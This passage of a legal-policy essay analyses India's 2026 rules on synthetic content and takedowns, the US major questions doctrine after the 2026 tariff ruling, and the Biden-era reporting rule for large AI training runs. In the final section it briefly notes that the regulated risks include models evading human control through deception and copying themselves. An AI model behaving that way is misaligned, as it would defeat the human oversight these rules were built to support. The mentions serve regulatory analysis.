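The fifth case was a public interest petition about deepfakes, in which the Gujarat High Court directed X to join the portal. On 14 August, X asked the court to modify that direction (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). The government then sought to transfer this case too, and the Supreme Court stayed it (Jain, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings*, 12 September 2026). On 11 September, the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions indefinitely (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026).

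As of early December 2026, no decision on the transfers had been reported. In October, the Supreme Court suggested that the Sahyog portal could detect and remove child abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). This shows some sympathy for the portal's purpose, but child abuse material is the easiest case for any takedown system, so the remark is little guide to how the Court would treat a post criticising a ministry.

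### What the February 2026 amendment requires

The ministry notified its amendment on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. It regulates "synthetically generated information", which has four elements in the definition that SCC Online (2026) sets out:

1. The material is audio, visual or audio-visual.
2. Someone has used a computer resource to create or alter it artificially or algorithmically.
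3. It appears to be real, authentic or true.
4. It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

A chatbot's written answer and an obvious cartoon therefore both fall outside the definition, although a minister later listed synthetic text among the threats behind the rules. The amendment also excludes routine editing, such as colour correction, provided it does not materially distort the meaning. It likewise excludes good-faith work on documents and teaching materials, as long as it produces no false record, and changes that only improve accessibility or translation.

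Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content have the heaviest duties. They must use reasonable technical measures, which may be automated, to stop users from making unlawful material. The banned categories include child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, material on obtaining explosives or weapons, and false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive. All other content that meets the definition needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata identifying the tool. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

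Large social media platforms must also ask users, before a post goes live, whether it is synthetic, take proportionate technical steps to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows synthetic content in breach of the rules counts as having failed its due diligence and risks losing its safe harbour.

Rule 4(4) requires the same large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to material they have already blocked under legal orders, according to Jha in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*. The 2021 version required them only to "endeavour" to use such tools. The new duty covers authentic posts as well as synthetic ones.

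The amendment also shortened several deadlines:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another urgent complaint seeking removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to any unlawful content that is the subject of a valid order or notice, including orders and notices sent through Sahyog, although many headlines describe it as a rule for AI content. Under this limit, X would have had three hours to read the notice about the stampede posts that led to its lawsuit, take legal advice and decide whether to risk its immunity.

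#### Two errors in accounts of the rules

The consultation draft of October 2025 required a label covering at least 10% of an image and a disclosure during the first 10% of an audio clip. The ministry dropped both requirements from the final rules, according to *India mandates 3-hour takedown for AI content*. Singh (2026) notes in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that a more flexible "prominent" standard replaced them. Some accounts still refer to the 10% image label.

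The rules are also already in force, since a consultation notice that the ministry issued in March lists the February amendment among those already made. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the rules in August as a draft open for public comment, but a ministry statement in the same article refers to labelling that they "have mandated". The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, described the three-hour deadline to Parliament as a current requirement, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

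### Whether section 79 supports the new duties

The ministry relied on its general rule-making power and two specific items in section 87, according to Chambers. It had cited the same two items for the fact-check rule. Labels and filters are not a blocking procedure either, so the new duties depend mainly on the power in section 79(2) to prescribe guidelines.

Labelling and user declarations fit that power reasonably well. Asking an uploader whether a video is synthetic is a sensible precaution for a video host. The post stays up, and no official decides whether its message is true. The act does not mention labels or metadata, so a challenger could repeat Patel's point that a guideline cannot create new substantive law. But a power to issue "other guidelines" would be almost useless if it covered only duties already in the act.

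The duties on AI tools are harder to defend. Section 79 protects a company from liability for *other people's* information, and generally only if the company does not select or modify what it transmits. A company whose model turns a one-line prompt into a video may never have had safe harbour for that video. If so, it loses nothing when the ministry withdraws it. The threat of withdrawal works mainly against a company that runs both an image generator and a social network, because breaking the rules on the generator could endanger the network's immunity. The hypothetical chatbot licence had the same problem.

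The government has not resolved this uncertainty. It told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot or other AI service is an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This is probably correct as law, but it gives developers little guidance. It also means that a frontier model offered through its developer's own app may fall largely outside a regime that works by threatening to withdraw safe harbour.

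Proactive filtering is also difficult to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal*. Under that ruling's reading of section 79(3)(b), platforms act on a court order or government notice and do not have to judge for themselves which posts are unlawful. A toolmaker that must stop unlawful videos from being created has to make that judgement, usually with software. The ministry can reply that filters fall under section 79(2) instead, but the Bombay judges applied Article 19(2) to the fact-check rule despite the same distinction.

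Most of the banned categories would probably survive that test, since they involve serious crimes or fall under grounds such as decency and public order. The ban on deceptive depictions is the most vulnerable to challenge. It would cover a convincing fake video of a minister dancing at a wedding, even if the video didn't defame anyone or incite anything. Falsehood is not one of the grounds in Article 19(2), which is largely why the fact-check rule failed. But the ban is defined more narrowly than the fact-check rule's "fake or false or misleading", and it gives no official the power to declare a video false. A court might therefore limit it to fakes that cause some recognised harm, although the third judge in Bombay refused to save the fact-check rule by narrowing it.

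Rule 4(4) involves less judgement, because the software only has to match new uploads against content that the platform has already blocked. Without such matching, a user could repost a banned video within minutes. But whether a post is lawful can depend on its context, and a news report may contain the same clip as the post that led to the original order. The filter also greatly widens the effect of each official notice, because an officer who persuades a platform to block one video can, in practice, have every identical copy blocked without looking at any of them.

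#### The government's case and the missing consultation

The government has a good practical case for faster takedowns. Officials say 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and a fake video released the night before an election could do harm well before that deadline. Prasada told Parliament that labels and traceable metadata would help users recognise synthetic content and prevent deception. Critics answer that three hours leaves little time for human review, so platforms will rely on automated systems that may remove satire and political commentary. Smaller companies will also find the technical duties expensive.

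Another objection was to how the ministry made the rules. The October 2025 draft dealt mainly with labels and user declarations. Critics complained that it lacked some of the final version's prohibitions, so the public never had a chance to comment on them. This is a fair criticism of the process but probably a weak ground for a lawsuit, because Section 87 requires the government to lay rules before Parliament but not to publish a draft first. An American agency that added a major prohibition after the comment period would face much more legal risk, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal. In India, a challenger would have to argue that the missing consultation is evidence that the rule was arbitrary.

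### The Delhi petitions and the Madhya Pradesh ruling

On 19 November 2026, the Delhi High Court asked for responses to a petition by the legal news service LiveLaw, which wants Instagram to restore two short videos reporting on Supreme Court proceedings. The petition also challenges the rules' new filtering duty, which makes automated blocking mandatory, as LiveLaw (2026) itself reported.

A week later, Manu Jain, a national secretary of the main opposition party's youth wing, the Indian Youth Congress, challenged the constitutionality of Rule 4(4). Jain alleges that Meta has been using the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for automatic blocking. According to Jha, the blocked posts included a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers, and content about a lecture at the University of Chicago, which Meta restored the same day.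 Meta's notices cited an automated system it had introduced to comply with the rules. Jain says nobody has disclosed an order or a reason.

The allegation, if accurate, is strong evidence of harm, but it only partly supports the case against the rule. Rule 4(4) covers identical content, and a birthday message is not identical to a blocked post just because both include Gandhi's photograph. The government can argue that Meta went further than the law required, and the court could then order Meta to restore the posts while leaving the rule in place.

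Jain's best response is that the rules encourage this mistake. A platform may lose its immunity for blocking too little but faces no comparable penalty for blocking too much. According to Digital Policy Alert's *India*, the ministry's guidance confirms that removing content in compliance with the rules does not affect safe harbour. The third judge in the fact-check case took this kind of incentive seriously, relying partly on that rule's chilling effect on platforms.

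Jain and LiveLaw may have to wait for a ruling. Seventeen other petitions against the 2021 rules were already pending in the Delhi High Court in October 2025, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025), and the government could ask the Supreme Court to take over the new cases as well.

The Madhya Pradesh High Court has upheld a different part of the rules. In *Anmol Jain v. Union of India*, a content creator challenged Instagram's removal of his posts and suspension of his account. At a hearing in September 2026, the court told him not to use Instagram if he was not satisfied (Pahwa, 2026, *'Don't Use Instagram If You're Not Satisfied'*). In October it dismissed his petition and upheld Rule 3(1)(b)(iv), under which platforms remove posts that infringe copyright (Pahwa, 2026, *MP High Court Upholds IT Rules*).

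The ruling helps the government a little, because the copyright entry is on the same list of prohibited material as the fact-check condition was. But copyright infringement was unlawful long before the ministry wrote these rules, and other laws define it in detail. A platform enforcing that entry applies existing law to a dispute between private parties. The ruling therefore does little to support the ban on deceptive depictions, which the ministry wrote itself, or automated copies of government takedowns.

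### The March 2024 advisory on AI models

The ministry's most direct attempt to control the release of AI models was an advisory, which ranks well below a rule. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users. Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and report on their compliance within fifteen days. After protests from the technology industry, a minister said the permission requirement did not apply to startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that still required labelling but not permission or a compliance report.

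No court had time to rule on the original advisory, which would have been very difficult to defend. It relied on the due diligence duties in the 2021 rules, none of which required permission to release a product. Section 79(2) refers to guidelines the government may "prescribe", and the act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. An advisory the ministry sends to companies does not meet this definition. The terms "under-testing" and "unreliable" were also very vague, since developers keep testing their models after release and every language model makes mistakes.

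A large platform might still have complied to protect its safe harbour. In March 2026 the ministry proposed to make such compliance a legal duty. Draft Rule 3(4), in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories, clarifications and codes of practice as part of their due diligence under section 79. In August an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

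Under the draft, an advisory would have to name its legal basis, specify whom it covers, and be consistent with the act and the rules. It would also have to address how to implement or interpret duties that already exist in that part of the rules. The 2024 permission requirement would probably fail these tests, because no existing duty called for a licence. An advisory on the size of AI labels would probably pass, so the ministry could bring back the abandoned 10% figure without amending the rules again.

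The ministry calls the draft "clarificatory and procedural", but Rule 3(4) would let an official add binding details by written order, without having to put them before either house of Parliament. A platform that lost its safe harbour for ignoring such an order could argue that the ministry had given itself the power to do by order what Parliament lets it do only through formal rules.

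## The US major questions doctrine after the 2026 tariff decision

Like the Bombay judges who reviewed the fact-check rule, American judges decide whether a federal rule stays within the power its parent statute grants. For the most consequential powers, they also require Congress to have granted the power clearly. This requirement, the major questions doctrine, has defeated measures that a statute's words could otherwise have supported. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three, but the six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine to do so.

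Their disagreement matters for AI because the doctrine is hardest to satisfy when an agency relies on an old, generally worded statute, and American agencies have mostly such statutes for regulating frontier models.

### How the doctrine works

A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the statute. If the words do not cover what the executive wants to do, the executive loses and the court does not need the major questions doctrine. The doctrine matters when a general phrase would cover the measure but Congress never mentioned the specific power, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained in his dissent in the Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

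The court then decides whether the power is major. The justices have never set a dollar threshold. They look at what the measure would cost, how many people it would affect, and whether Congress has considered something similar and declined to pass it. They are also suspicious when an agency claims a large new power under an old statute or regulates a subject outside its expertise.

If the power is major, the executive must show clear authorization from Congress. Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the earlier cases:

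1. Whether people would have expected the statute to cover this power when Congress passed it.
2. How earlier administrations interpreted it.
3. Whether the measure fits the agency's mission and expertise.
4. Whether the agency relies on a central provision or on an obscure one.

Novelty and expertise can therefore count twice, once in deciding whether a power is major and again in deciding whether Congress clearly granted it. Justice Neil Gorsuch accepts much the same list but treats the items as clues, so an agency can do well on one and still lose. Congress does not have to use any particular word. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have authorised tariffs just as the word "tariff" would, but he did not think a broad verb like "regulate" was enough.

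A major measure is invalid without clear authorization from Congress, however urgent the problem or careful the agency's evidence. Another round of public comment cannot fix this. The agency has to find a different statute that authorizes the measure, narrow the measure until it is no longer major, or persuade Congress to authorize it.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the executive claimed | Scale |
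|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halting evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Requiring vaccination at work | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Moving the power industry away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
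| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancelling student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "Regulate" the "importation" of foreign property | Imposing tariffs | $4 trillion in projected deficit reduction |

#### West Virginia v. EPA

*West Virginia v. EPA* concerned the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's 2015 limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had previously required plants to run more cleanly, but the 2015 limits were so strict that coal plants could meet them only by producing less electricity or by paying for cleaner generation elsewhere. In effect, the agency was deciding how much of the country's power should come from coal.

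The plan would have cost billions of dollars, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. The EPA had never claimed such a power under this provision, which Chief Justice John Roberts called a little-used part of the act. The agency also did not normally manage the national balance between energy sources. The majority therefore looked for clear authorization and found the word "system" far too vague to provide it. The EPA kept its older power to require cleaner operation at each plant.

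By then the Court had already stayed the plan, in 2016, and it never took effect.

#### Biden v. Nebraska

The Biden administration planned to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most student borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received a Pell Grant, which is federal aid for students from poorer families. The total of $430 billion was about a quarter of the $1.6 trillion in government student loans that the Congressional Research Service (2023) reported for the end of 2022. The administration relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which let the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency, and cited the pandemic as the emergency.

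Roberts, again writing for six justices, began with ordinary interpretation. He reasoned that to modify something is to change it modestly, and that earlier secretaries had used the act for minor adjustments. He then cited the doctrine as further support, since no secretary had claimed a power of this size before. An agency can lose a major questions case even on a subject it knows well. Managing student loans is the Education Department's job, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett conceded in a separate opinion that the department was not acting entirely outside its usual field.

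### What six justices held about the tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency use economic powers against an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. These powers include regulating or prohibiting imports, but the act does not specifically authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on all trading partners. He raised the rate on most Chinese goods on two consecutive days, bringing it to 145%.

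Small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs. The justices ruled against the tariffs in *V.O.S. Selections*. They ordered the dismissal of its companion case, *Learning Resources*, which gives the decision its name, because the two companies that brought it had sued in the wrong court.

All six justices in the majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion that interprets IEEPA. The government argued that the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the act, authorize tariffs. But it could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. In IEEPA, "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

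The six justices decided only that "regulate" does not include tariffs. They expressly declined to define what else a president may do under that word, so the decision does not directly threaten embargoes or sanctions.

### The plurality on emergencies and foreign affairs

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, so that part is a plurality opinion, without the support of a majority of the Court. Roberts thought the doctrine applied with particular force because taxation is one of Congress's core powers. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it normally mentions tariffs explicitly and limits them. One statute, for example, caps them at 15% and 150 days. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost half a century.

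The government asked the Court to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, arguing that Congress writes them broadly because nobody can predict the next emergency. Roberts answered that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case. He also worried about how long emergencies last. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one that dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end an emergency over a president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto.

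Roberts's reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower. Presidents have some constitutional powers of their own over foreign affairs, and Congress may want to give them flexibility. But the government admitted that the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone. Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress had given that power away in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". This wording leaves room for courts to rule differently on export controls, including those on AI chips.

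The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) suggests that challengers can now use the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions. They can make that argument, but the firm describes some of the plurality's points as holdings when only three justices supported them.

The firm's advice on fees and penalties is more useful for AI policy. It recommends that litigants challenge those that an agency imposes under a general power to regulate, because the plurality put so much weight on Congress's control of taxation. An agency that charged AI developers for reviewing their models would be safer from such a challenge if Congress had specifically authorised the charge.

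### Kagan's route by ordinary interpretation

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the tariffs were unlawful even without the major questions doctrine. IEEPA lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction in foreign property. Kagan counted 99 powers from these combinations and observed that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. A tax would not fit among them as a quota or a quarantine would. She also relied on Congress's habit of limiting tariff powers and on the fact that none of the eight presidents before 2025 had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

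Much of Kagan's reasoning resembles the plurality's, and Gorsuch accused her of applying the doctrine under another name. He argued that she had read equally broad statutes generously in the coal and student loan cases. Kagan replied that she had used the same method each time and that the results differed because the statutes did.

The difference would affect the outcome in a closer case. Kagan uses history and common sense to find the best reading of a statute, then follows it. Under Gorsuch's approach, an agency with the best reading can still lose if Congress did not speak clearly enough.

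Jackson added that judges should consult the reports of the congressional committees that worked on the bill. The Senate report on IEEPA described the power as one to "control or freeze property transactions", with no mention of raising revenue.

### Gorsuch and Barrett on where the doctrine comes from

Gorsuch traces the doctrine to the constitutional rule that only Congress makes federal law. He also argues that courts have long required clear authorization for extraordinary uses of delegated power. In a 1786 case, an English company that regulated cutlers had seized badly made forks under its general power to make bylaws. The court ruled against the company because Parliament had not expressly granted it such a power.

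His practical argument is that court mistakes in the executive's favour are hard to reverse. If a court wrongly finds a large power in an old statute, Congress needs a new law to take it back, and the president who benefits can veto that law. If a court wrongly denies the power, the mistake is easier to correct, since a president who wants the power will sign a bill granting it.

Barrett regards the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation. Her best-known example, from the student loan case, is a babysitter who is given a credit card and told to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel, most people would say she exceeded her instructions, even though the children had fun. Gorsuch replied that the example works only because the babysitter is acting for someone else. The other parent, given the same instruction,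 could have taken the children on the same trip.

Barrett and Gorsuch may not be far apart, as Barrett said. She accepts that less obvious clues can show what Congress meant, but she understands Gorsuch to require precise words for every major power. She objects to judges rejecting the most natural reading of a law because they would prefer Congress to make big decisions. An agency whose statute naturally covers AI models without naming them would therefore have a better chance of persuading Barrett than Gorsuch.

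### The dissents

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and his lawyers later defended it under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. An appeals court agreed in 1975, and a year later the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Congress then reused the word "regulate" in IEEPA in 1977. Kavanaugh also found it absurd that a president could ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them.

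This history is the government's best evidence, because a well-informed reader in 1977 would have known about both presidents' measures. But Nixon had originally relied on different statutes, and the appeals court that upheld his tariff stressed that it was limited. The oil statute also mentioned duties in a neighbouring provision. The majority answered the $1 tariff argument by saying that a tax differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the government. That is a good reason for Congress to guard the taxing power closely, even if a ban does more damage to trade.

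Kavanaugh argued separately that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs. The Court had never applied it there, and Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad powers abroad. He cited the detention of an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, which the Court allowed under a general authorization to use military force. Gorsuch answered that presidents have wartime powers of their own, but this president had conceded that he had no independent power over peacetime tariffs.

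The tariffs have been expensive to unwind. Arnold & Porter estimated on the day of the ruling that the government had collected $170 billion from them, and a later account puts the total above $200 billion. Kavanaugh predicted that presidents could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes. Trump has since used other statutes to reimpose some of them, and challengers have sued again.

### Which propositions have a majority

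| Proposition | Justices who supported it in 2026 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorise tariffs | 6 | Binding |
| Presidents have no inherent power to impose peacetime tariffs | 6 | Binding, and the government conceded it |
| The major questions doctrine defeats these tariffs | 3 | No majority |
| Emergency statutes get no exemption from the doctrine | 3 | No majority in this case, but *Nebraska* rejected a very similar argument |
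| The doctrine applies to tariffs despite their effect on foreign affairs | 3 | Open |
| Major domestic measures need clear authorization | 6 accept some version | Binding under *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* |

The last row matters most for AI rules. The three dissenters voted to uphold the tariffs, but they support the doctrine in domestic cases, and Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it. A licensing scheme for American AI developers would therefore come before six justices who accept some form of the doctrine, but perhaps only three of them would apply it to a measure aimed at foreign companies.

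Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, thinks the doctrine has weakened. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided any point differently without the doctrine. Levin also considers Barrett's support nominal, now that she equates the doctrine with ordinary interpretation.

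He is probably right that the doctrine made no difference to the tariffs. But even without Barrett, five justices have written or joined opinions that require more than ordinary interpretation would. They also had little chance to show what the doctrine adds in this case, because the government lost under ordinary interpretation too.

Kagan had already argued, in her dissent in the coal case, that the doctrine stops Congress from leaving technical subjects to experts. Gorsuch argues that it protects Congress, because officials have every incentive to exploit loose wording. Congress can still delegate to experts if it does so explicitly. The doctrine mainly hampers agencies that must deal with a new technology before Congress has legislated on it.

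### Loper Bright and the net neutrality rules

A court can strike down an AI rule even if the rule is not major. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, arose from a rule that made herring boats pay up to $710 a day for onboard observers. That is far less than $430 billion, but the decision applies to rules of any size.

Courts still accept an agency's choice where Congress left that choice to the agency, for example by letting it define a term or act where it finds action "appropriate". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress could therefore let an agency set and update a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model, and judges would not have to pick the right number.

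The Federal Communications Commission had no such choice with its net neutrality rules. The 2024 rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for faster delivery. The commission could impose these duties only if broadband was a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act. It had much less power over an "information service".

The commission had changed its answer as control of the White House changed. It chose the stricter category in 2015, the lighter one in 2017 and the stricter one again in 2024. A federal appeals court in Washington had deferred to the commission on the first two decisions, although they contradicted each other.

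On 2 January 2025 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, interpreted the statute for itself and set the rules aside. The act defines an information service as one that offers a capability for, among other things, "retrieving" information via telecommunications. The judges found that broadband providers offer at least that, since their customers use the connection to retrieve information stored elsewhere. They did not rely on the major questions doctrine, although an earlier panel of the same court had suspended the rules in August 2024 because it thought they probably raised a major question. Kavanaugh had made that argument against the 2015 version as an appeals judge.

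The ruling also limits future commissions. As long as courts deferred, a new majority could reclassify broadband by adopting another reasonable reading. Now a commission that wants the stricter category has to persuade a court that the Sixth Circuit was wrong, or ask Congress to change the definition. The end of deference could protect an AI rule in the same way. If a court upholds the rule because it follows from the best reading of the statute, a later administration cannot simply replace that reading with one it prefers. It could still repeal the rule if the statute makes regulation optional.

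### How often agencies win

The law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied how agencies fared in court while deference lasted. They examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions that cited the deference precedent. The courts upheld 71% of the interpretations. Agencies' success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied deference than when they did not.

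The gap probably overstates what agencies lost in 2024, because judges may have been more willing to defer when the agency already had a good case. Agencies can also adapt by writing more cautious rules. Still, the figures suggest that deference decided a substantial number of cases.

The government's record in major questions disputes at the Supreme Court is much worse. Since 2021 it has lost all five cases in the table near the start of this section, but it won *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), which Kavanaugh also counts as a case about a major power. Six cases that the justices chose to hear cannot establish a reliable success rate for ordinary agency rules, most of which never reach the Supreme Court.

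On the day the Court blocked the workplace vaccination rule in *NFIB v. OSHA*, it allowed the health department, in *Biden v. Missouri*, to require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers. Neither statute mentioned covid vaccines. But the health department had long set safety conditions for hospitals, whereas the workplace regulator had never adopted a broad public health measure of this kind. The same distinction would help an AI rule from an agency that already supervises the relevant activity, such as a medical regulator's rule on diagnostic software.

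### Nondelegation after Consumers' Research

A statute that clearly grants a power satisfies the major questions doctrine, but the grant must also satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad power to collect telecommunications subsidies because Congress had set a policy and limits. The challengers to the tariffs raised nondelegation, but no justice relied on it to strike them down. Kavanaugh warned that the challengers' version of the argument would have defeated the tariffs even if Congress had mentioned tariffs by name.

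Gorsuch thought an unlimited tariff power would have difficulty passing even the lenient test the Court now uses. He also noted that Kagan's opinion in *Consumers' Research* calls for more guidance when a power affects the whole economy, and suggested that this might explain her vote on the tariffs. A statute that let an agency regulate AI "in the public interest" throughout the economy would be more vulnerable to this objection than one limited to specific dangers from the most capable models.

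Thomas proposed a different limit in his own dissent. He thinks Congress may delegate many of its powers freely, including control of imports, because importing is a privilege. But it may not delegate the power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property, even in a clearly worded statute. On this view, Congress could let the president restrict imports of AI hardware but could not let an agency write rules that send American developers to prison. No other justice joined his opinion, and adopting it would require the Court to rethink many precedents.

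### Whether the doctrine reaches enforcement actions

Agencies can also enforce a statute against one company without first making a rule. When the SEC sued cryptocurrency firms for selling unregistered securities, the firms argued that the doctrine barred the suits because the commission was claiming power over a whole industry without clear authorization. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the argument, partly because he did not consider cryptocurrency as important to the economy as energy or tobacco. He also thought the companies were using an exceptional doctrine to disrupt the commission's routine work. Another federal judge in New York rejected the same defence from the exchange Coinbase in 2024.

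Courts have good reasons to treat enforcement differently from rulemaking. A lawsuit binds only the defendant, and a judge decides what the statute means before the company has to pay anything. If every defendant could invoke the size of its industry, large companies would be harder to sue than small ones for the same conduct.

The opposing argument is that an agency should not obtain through lawsuits a power it could not claim by rule. Some older cases that Gorsuch cites support this. *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) and *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941) both arose from orders against a single company, and the Court looked for clear authority in each. The tariffs were not an agency rule either, although the plurality did not need to discuss enforcement.

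The better approach is probably to look at the power the agency claims. The Federal Trade Commission may act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If it sued an AI developer for lying about its safety tests, the doctrine should not matter, because the commission has brought deception cases for decades. It might instead argue that releasing any frontier model without its approval is unfair. If it won, every other developer would in practice need to seek permission first, so a court would have good reason to require the same clear authorization as it would for a licensing rule.

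## The Biden reporting rule for large AI training runs

In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest AI training runs, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping the military supplied. The department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. No court decided whether the act authorised the reporting requirement. A later president could try the same approach, and whether it would work depends largely on how much the government demands from developers.

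### Thresholds, deadlines and penalties

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerns "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses.

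Nobody can tell whether an unfinished model will fit that description, so Biden set compute thresholds to apply until the commerce secretary chose other technical conditions.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
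| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 Gbit/s, in one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 Gbit/s |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
| Penalty | None stated | None stated |

A cluster at the size threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

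Developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded the weights against theft. Finally, they had to report the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. These included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

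On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Its proposed rule, published on 11 September (Federal Register, 2024), would have replaced this single survey with permanent quarterly reporting. A company would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July or October about any large training run planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped training large models would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

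The bureau also added a fourth subject, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. It attributed all four to Biden's order, although the order lists only three for developers.

The reporting burden was small. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The penalty was also small, because the Defense Production Act itself sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for refusing to supply information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A company that can afford a training run of this size would hardly notice the fine, although it might worry about its reputation or its government contracts.

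AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order with one of his own, and the quarterly reports never began. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI includes some similar tasks but does not go as far as licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

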